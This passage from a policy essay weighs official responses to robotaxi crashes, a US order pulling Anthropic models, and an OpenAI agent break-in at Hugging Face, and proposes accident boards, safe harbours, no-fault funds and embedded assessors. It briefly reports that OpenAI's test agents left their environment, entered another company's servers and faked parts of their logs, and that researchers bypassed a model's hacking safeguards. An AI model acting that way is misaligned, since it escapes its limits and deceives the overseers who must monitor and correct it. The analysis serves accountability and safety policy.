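| 85% fewer serious crashes | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 more |
| 40% fewer | 0.12 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 more |
| 20% fewer | 0.16 | 3.2 | 3.2 | None |
| The same | 0.20 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 fewer |
| Twice as many | 0.40 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 fewer |

The first two rows use real findings. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than a human benchmark over 56.7 million driverless miles, with a confidence interval of about 39% to 99%. At either end of that range, suspending a fleet like Waymo's for five months would cause more serious-injury crashes than it prevented.

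An official who suspects a new fault does not have to rely on the average. If the choice is between the first row and the last, a suspension breaks even when the chance of the last row is 2.6 ÷ (2.6 + 4.8), or about 35%. Suspending the fleet in the first row for only one week would add about 0.12 serious crashes, few enough to justify finding out whether the software has a dangerous fault. A suspension can also make up for the crashes it adds if it leads to a repair that the company would otherwise have postponed, as happened at Cruise. If the state suspends one company while its rivals keep running, some passengers will switch to another robotaxi, which lowers s.

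The rates are much less certain than they look in the table. Serious crashes are rare, so the estimate for Waymo is based on a handful of events. Waymo employees did the comparison, and they had to adjust the human figures for the kinds of road the robotaxis use and for crashes that drivers never report. The rate describes one company's software at one time, so it can't be assumed to hold for Tesla or Baidu, or even for Waymo's own cars after a major update or a move to icy roads.

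It is even harder to judge a fleet's safety from deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as that would have a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death and a 12% chance of having three or more. It would have to drive about 250 million miles with no deaths before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than the national average. A single fatal crash is therefore weak evidence of a fleet's overall safety, though investigators may learn a great deal from how it happened.

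### China's two responses

On 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said the car was driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within seconds.

The Chinese government soon restricted the terms car makers could use to advertise such systems. In September 2025, it proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. *China Moves to Tighten Rules on L2 Driving Assistance* (Sagathevan, 2025) describes these systems as a major selling point for new cars in China. A second consultation, on a complete draft, ran for a week in April 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems*). The industry ministry announced the final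 standard on 2 July (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The suspension formula does not fit this case because the cars stay on the road with the same drivers. The measure reduces harm if it makes supervised driving safer without imposing an unreasonable burden. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on how the system interacts with the driver, data recording, user training and the manufacturer's safety guarantees. The interaction rules address the problem in the Xiaomi crash, where the driver had almost no time to take over. The advertising limits look more like token action, but they imposed little burden and may help drivers who would otherwise trust the car too much.

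The government issued the final standard fifteen months after the crash and asked for comments twice, which suggests that officials did not act in a panic. The crash may have sped up a standard that would have become necessary anyway as these systems spread. To judge whether the standard is worth its cost, researchers would need crash rates for the same drivers on the same roads with and without driver assistance. The data-recording rule could eventually make that comparison possible.

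The Chinese government moved much faster after a failure in which nobody was reported hurt. In March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, leaving some passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). In April, three agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews, and China stopped issuing new licences, according to a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources and was carried in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new pilot projects or enter more cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped during the investigation, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage,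 Bloomberg News reports*.

Outside Wuhan, the freeze left existing robotaxis on the road, so the only loss was the miles that new cars would have driven. The effect of those miles on the number of crashes can't be estimated without reliable crash rates for Chinese robotaxis. The formula also leaves out what alarmed the authorities, because using a crash rate per mile assumes that cars fail independently. A hundred cars that stop together can block an ambulance or cause a pile-up, and this can't be predicted from the fleet's earlier record.

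Although the freeze punished companies whose cars had not failed, much like the spillover in the experiments, a review of the whole industry was reasonable because any fleet that depends on central systems could fail in the same way. Semafor points out that Waymo had suffered a milder outage in San Francisco. After the review, China resumed issuing permits in some cities, and the software company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). A mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles will take effect on 1 July 2027 (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*). A short freeze on growth was a modest response to a failure on this scale.

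### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared an attack, although there had been no accident. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against certain hacking tasks. Using the method to attack a computer system would have been deliberate misuse of the model.

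The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone, and complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had earlier failed to persuade the company to pause the release, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

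Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

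As in the robotaxi calculation, the order's benefit depends on what hackers would have used instead. If they could get the same help from GPT-5.5, removing Fable prevented almost no attacks. If Sacks was right and Fable offered something its rivals did not, the order prevented whatever attacks would have happened before Anthropic repaired the safeguard. Either way, it took the models away from every customer, including people who use them to defend computer systems. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the danger. A ban on foreigners is also a poor match for the danger, since Americans can misuse a model too.

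On the public evidence, the order looks like an overreaction, at least in its scope. The government may have had better evidence than it released. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, though nobody outside the government has seen it, and thinks Commerce probably used its power to require export licences by letter, without the usual public consultation.

Fear of blame is one possible motive for the June order. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, until Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April. Having dismissed the risks and then been warned about the model, officials would have been easy to blame for an attack carried out with it. But the government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and the order may have been meant to punish the company. The Pentagon had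 named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

Commerce lifted the order within three weeks. On 26 June it let some organisations use Mythos again, after deciding that there were "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It then dropped the remaining restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this reversal as part of recurring flip-flopping. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, after promising to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

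The two sides negotiated those terms in private, so other companies can only guess at them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that officials should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before pulling a widely used model. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this order, which lasted 19 days, but a written finding would have let Anthropic contest the facts. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing test results with the government if those results can trigger a ban. Amazon's warning about Fable did trigger one, so the next company to find a bypass in a partner's model has a reason to tell only that partner.

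Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions amount to a licensing system anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework in October, so nobody outside the government could tell which models it covered.

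### A bill that would have missed the break-in

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the incident. But the draft on Lieu's website, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

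The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, if the company sells access and earns at least $500 million a year from them. After an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down a model. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

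The bill is much broader than California's law in one way, because a model that hides its actions from a monitoring system would trigger it even without deaths, damage or increased risk of catastrophe. According to METR, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, which fits the bill's description of hiding actions well. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch, and adds that the bill covers systems offered to customers, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

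OpenAI might not qualify for the bill's exclusion for red-teaming and "other structured testing." The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents left that environment when they reached another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would have a case that the exclusion applies. A shutdown switch would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI did not know about it until days after it began.

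Senator Mark Warner had already suggested that the National Security Agency should test powerful models before release, and said after the break-in that it showed "precisely why" such testing was needed, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill on outside audits, also appeared on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces it to a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old. The accident led legislators to bring forward bills they had already written, so the bills were less hasty than they looked but also less suited to what had happened.

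### Blaming open models for a closed model's attack

The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, meaning that OpenAI kept their weights on its own computers. But the debate in Washington soon turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Industry groups feared a ban. Dozens of companies signed a letter against one on 24 July, and three days later a coalition led by Nvidia announced that it would build open tools for cyber defence, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

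Some of this concern predated the admission. Axios reported on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's announcement, that the administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. There are also good reasons to worry about open models, regardless of what happened at Hugging Face. Perrigo writes that they are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed models, that users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and that nobody can recall every copy. If closed models could carry out the attack in July, open ones might be able to by the winter.

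The incident is better evidence for the other side. Hugging Face said it needed a Chinese open-weight model to detect the intruder because a closed model refused to help with the security work. A ban on such models would not have protected anyone from OpenAI's agents, and it would have made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself. Anthropic did not join the coalition, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never supported a ban and wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed.

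A ban would also face practical obstacles. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

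### From a ban to three detailed bills

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with warning signs listed in the bill. The bill goes much further than evidence from the break-in alone supports, but its sponsors base their case on where the technology is heading.

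By early December, legislators had put forward three more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main feature |
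|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

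The SAFE AI Act fits the break-in most closely. It would require testing before companies use models internally as well as before release, and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to. Under the Act, evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the agents' behaviour in May. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have applied yet, because OpenAI had not tried to release the model. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once.

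### What has passed

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, amid what Solender (2026) called a rare bipartisan moment in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

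Blame politics may explain part of this. A legislator can show voters a response by introducing a bill within days, but passing one takes months of compromise that few voters notice. The parties and the states also disagree about what the law should say. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding rules on audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand. Lieu would reject any bill that stops states from going further.

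The executive branch has moved faster because it needs no votes. Besides the June order, a White House task force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Officials can reverse such measures just as quickly, as Anthropic found in June.

### Do accidents correct years of neglect?

Some people think the greater danger is too little regulation, and that accidents help correct it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government so worried about stifling AI that it opposed state attempts to regulate the most capable models. If the rules are already too weak, a frightened legislature may come closer to the right level of regulation than a calm one that does nothing. Hashim and colleagues welcomed the December bills because vague calls to do something had become text that addresses the risks.

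An accident can also be good evidence. Suppose that before July an official saw a 5% chance that the labs had poor control over their models. Suppose also that the chance of a break-in within a year was 50% if control was poor and 2% if it was good. After one break-in, the official should raise the chance of poor control to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.019), or about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show that one event can justify a large change in policy if it would rarely happen under good control. OpenAI's later notices to more than 100 organisations suggest that the official would have been right.

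A death involving a robotaxi is much weaker evidence, because even safe fleets eventually kill someone. Over 100 million miles, a fleet as safe as the average American driver has about a 70% chance of at least one death, and a fleet twice as dangerous has about a 91% chance. An official who thought there was a 10% chance that a fleet was the more dangerous kind should raise that estimate only to about 13% after at least one death over that distance. The public may be equally angry after both events, so officials cannot judge the strength of the evidence from its anger.

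Even when public alarm is justified, it does not determine which rule legislators should adopt. The Kill Switch bill was ready within two days of OpenAI's admission, but it excludes testing. The SAFE AI Act took more than four months and would place evaluators where the break-in began. This is only one comparison, but it gives legislators a reason to promise a law in the weeks after an accident and write it in the months after the investigation.

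## Ways to learn from accidents and still hold people to account

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators and gave them six days. Victims need a better way to get the facts, and so do legislators who want to base a law on them. The American transport sector has had a better way to establish the facts of accidents for decades.

### An investigator that does not assign fault

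The NTSB lets companies that know the equipment join an investigation as "parties". Their engineers help collect evidence, but the board excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. It can subpoena records and witnesses. Investigators publish the factual record, and the board's members then vote on a probable cause, contributing factors and recommendations. Parties must not release their own account before then. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla published details that suggested the driver was at fault. Tesla said it had withdrawn.

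A federal statute bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations exempt its investigators' factual reports, so a victim's lawyer can use the measurements and data but not the finding of probable cause. The statute does not cover prosecutions, so it protects a company facing a lawsuit better than a safety driver facing a criminal charge.

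The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016, and the independent agency that Dixon and Frase recommend would do similar work. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need investigative powers because they often cannot know which details matter until after a serious event. With such powers, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could have looked beyond the few weeks that OpenAI let outsiders examine. They could have questioned the team that noticed the agents' messages in May and found out when the people who wrote OpenAI's July posts learned of the messages.

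Companies can ignore a board that only makes recommendations. In September 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six car makers to restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still had not replied by February 2020. The Key Largo crash happened 19 months after the request, on a road that the victims' lawyers said Autopilot was not designed for.

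If the board could issue orders, it would have to investigate accidents that its own orders might have helped cause. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation to avoid that conflict. Congress could make a smaller change and require AI developers to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, as the transportation secretary already must. If a company refused a recommendation, the refusal would be on record before the next accident.

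### Just culture

Just culture is a safety practice that excuses honest mistakes and punishes recklessness and concealment. A 2014 EU aviation regulation protects people whose conduct was in line with their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. For harder cases, the psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether others with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation.

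Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that better definitions do not settle much, because gross negligence is a judgment someone makes about an act, not a fact investigators discover. For Dekker, the important question is who makes that judgment. In later editions he also distinguishes retribution, which involves asking which rule someone broke and what they deserve, from restoration, which involves asking who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it.

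Reason's test has a mixed result for Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe. Losing concentration was an ordinary human failure, but streaming a television show was not, even though other drivers had also broken Uber's phone ban. A panel applying the test might well have punished her. It should also have asked whether other managers would have removed the second employee from the car and left the recordings of drivers unwatched.

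Employers usually decide which mistakes are honest, even though the employer may be the party most at fault. Amazon called its outage "user error" although it controlled the permissions and the review rules. Dekker recommends involving people who know the work and have no stake in the result. Such a panel could also decide before learning how much harm followed, which would reduce the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgments of the surgeon.

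Staff need to know the rules before they speak up. Now that OpenAI has fired the three researchers, their colleagues may reasonably wonder what they can safely report and to whom. Illinois's SB 315 will provide confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections from 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Safe harbours for prompt disclosure

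A safe harbour is a rule that spares a company a penalty if the company meets certain conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency has operated one since the 1990s. A company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rules, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

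Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected early ideas of this kind for AI. Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), for example, proposed voluntary, confidential reports with limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would run the database and give each reporter a receipt, much as NASA does for pilots. The collection also includes a survey in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs. Yet Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no major lab with a reporting policy. A company that reports an accident bears the bad publicity alone while its competitors share the lessons, a disadvantage that survey respondents don't face.

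Arnold and Llerena point out that, without protection, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker points to product recalls, where regulators need both incentives for disclosure and credible consequences for companies that fail to act.

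A 21-day limit would have given OpenAI a reason to warn the Australian agencies sooner, since it took about four weeks to tell the first two. A safe harbour would have done less for Cruise, which could have avoided its fines for concealment by being honest. Losing its permit was a bigger threat than the fines, and no responsible agency would promise to keep a dangerous car on the road because its owner had been honest.

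A careless company could still use a confession to escape punishment, and a rule that excludes gross negligence leaves companies unsure whether they qualify for protection. For example, OpenAI restarted its tests after the agents had caused an outage, and Senator Hawley called that reckless. A lawyer advising the company on the day it discovered the break-in could not have known whether a regulator would agree.

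Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by setting separate rules for protecting the report and protecting the conduct. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps companies' incident reports out of court but leaves the underlying records open to victims' lawyers. On that model, a grossly negligent developer could still face a fine, but nobody could use its report to prove the case. A developer that concealed what happened would lose both protections. Victims could still claim damages and get the logs.

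### Paying victims without proving fault

Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated accident victims regardless of fault. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings. Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers fund the scheme. In exchange, victims cannot sue for compensation for injuries the scheme covers. Courts can still award exemplary damages for outrageous conduct, and prosecutors can bring charges.

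Under this scheme, Dillon Angulo would have received help soon after the Key Largo crash, instead of still waiting for money from a verdict that Tesla has appealed. But the parents of Naibel Benavides Leon, whose loss the jury valued at $59 million, would probably have received little beyond a funeral grant. Without a lawsuit over compensation, their lawyers might never have recovered the crash data. The scheme also covers injuries, not lost data or money, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

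Studies disagree about the effect on deterrence. Some American states limited lawsuits over car crashes when they introduced no-fault insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose as a result, while David Loughran (2001), at the research organisation RAND, found no clear effect on accidents. Drivers can die in their own crashes, which gives them a reason to be careful that software companies lack. Removing liability could therefore weaken a software company's caution more than a driver's.

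A levy based on each company's crash record would restore some of the incentive. Suppose a serious robotaxi crash costs the fund $1 million. A fleet with 0.03 such crashes per million miles would owe 3 cents a mile, and one with 0.2 would owe 20 cents. If both fleets drove the same distance and paid a flat rate, each would owe 11.5 cents a mile, and the safer company would subsidise the more dangerous one.

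Serious crashes are too rare for this to work smoothly. Over 10 million miles, the safer fleet would have a 74% chance of no serious crash at all, so its record would be weak evidence of its safety. The fund could also count minor crashes and near misses, but companies would then have a financial reason not to report them.

New Zealand separates compensation from accountability. A patient injured by medical treatment can claim from the national accident compensation fund and also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate, publish an opinion and refer serious cases for disciplinary action. A fund for AI accidents would need a similar body so that victims get an explanation as well as money.

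### Illinois's liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have removed developers' liability for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly, and it would not have created a fund. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

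To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. It did not have to meet these conditions for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU AI Act's safety requirements. OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice.

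Under the bill's thresholds, a developer whose carelessness led to 99 serious injuries could have owed damages to every victim, but with one more injury it might have owed nothing. No AI accident described so far came near either threshold, so the bill would not have changed any of those cases.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, collected the main criticisms of SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar very low. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed what it described as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reported a poll in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed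 exempting AI companies from liability, although the bill's protection was conditional.

OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. A better defence would be that no developer could pay for a catastrophe, and that unlimited liability might deter careful companies from building models. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem for American nuclear plants. It caps operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 capped what developers would pay without arranging another source of compensation for victims.

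OpenAI backed away within weeks. In written testimony in May, the company said it did not support the liability provision and had only been silent about it, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. That is hard to reconcile with its statement to *Wired* in April, or with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 instead, and the governor signed it on 6 July.

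### Assessors inside the labs

An embedded assessor works inside a lab before anything goes wrong, with access to some of the same records as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor with broad access might have connected the warnings in May with the outage in July before the tests resumed.

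Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

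The table compares three sets of terms. The first comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review that began before the October announcement.

| | METR's earlier review of Anthropic | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | METR, with no veto | Apollo, in two reports |
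| What the company may redact | Any part | Categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | METR stated that Anthropic had made none | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions |

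Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A similar rule in the summer could have kept an employee's account of the May warnings out of a report, although readers would at least have learned that something was missing.

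Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

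In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic replies in part that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. That does not address friendships or the company's power to end the arrangement. The right to publish helps, because evaluators can tell the public when a company obstructs them, as Apollo did within three weeks. But a company that dislikes what they publish does not have to invite them back.

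Legislation can remove that choice. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. This is narrower than searching training records for signs that a model is deceiving its developer, so an audit would complement embedded assessors rather than replace them.

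### What victims are owed

Victims can fairly object that most of these proposals are designed around the fears of companies and their employees. A company can also use the language of learning to avoid answering for what it did. It might describe an accident as a lesson for the whole industry, or blame "misalignment", without naming the decision that allowed the accident.

A process without blame should not punish honest mistakes, but it should still disclose the facts. Victims need to know who made the important decisions, what those people knew and what will change. NTSB staff brief families before the board announces major findings, and an AI accident board could do the same. A safe harbour could also require the company to give victims the account it gave the regulator, apart from details that would help an attacker.

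Hospitals provide some evidence that openness about errors can benefit both institutions and the people they harm. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, explaining them and offering compensation when its own review found the care inadequate. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. This approach is also easier for hospitals than for AI labs, because hospitals know who their patients are and can speak to them in person.

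Some victims will still want a public judgment, as Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon did when they refused to settle with Tesla. That is a good reason to keep the courts open to victims, even when the company has disclosed everything and paid promptly. It is also a reason to distinguish error from recklessness when judging executives as well as operators.

### Which proposals fit together

Embedded assessors and safe harbours strengthen each other. In the earlier model, disclosure costs less than silence when its cost (D) is below the expected cost of silence (qC). Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, while a safe harbour lowers D from 15 to 12 and raises C from 40 to 48 by treating concealment more harshly. With either measure alone, silence still costs less than disclosure. With both, disclosure costs 12 and silence has an expected cost of 14.4.

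| | D | q | C | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Silence |
| Assessor only | 15 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Silence |
| Safe harbour only | 12 | 0.1 | 48 | 4.8 | Silence |
| Both | 12 | 0.3 | 48 | 14.4 | Disclosure |

An assessor also needs a just culture, since employees will not speak freely to someone whose report could get them fired. An independent board can work with either arrangement, but it should do its own interviews, because an assessor who has worked in a lab for months may have missed the same warnings as the staff.

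No-fault compensation is harder to combine with the other measures. If it replaces lawsuits, victims lose their power to demand records, so it should be adopted only alongside an investigator who has that power. A legislature could instead let a compensation fund pay victims first and let them sue for the remainder, as long as the fund recovers its money from any award. Companies would probably oppose this because they would face both a levy and lawsuits.

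A shield like SB 3444 fits poorly with all of these approaches. It reduces what developers stand to lose from the worst accidents, which gives them less reason to disclose, and it takes compensation away from the victims who need it most. A cap on liability could work only if developers first paid into a fund large enough to cover the harm.

In the invented crash, the car maker would have a deadline under a safe harbour for handing over the supplier's email, and would lose its protection if it hid the email. A panel from outside the company would decide whether the driver's glance was an honest mistake, and would ask the same about the managers who switched off the alarm. The cyclist's family would receive money within weeks and could still sue. The board would examine everyone's decisions, including the licensing agency's decision to leave known software errors off its form.
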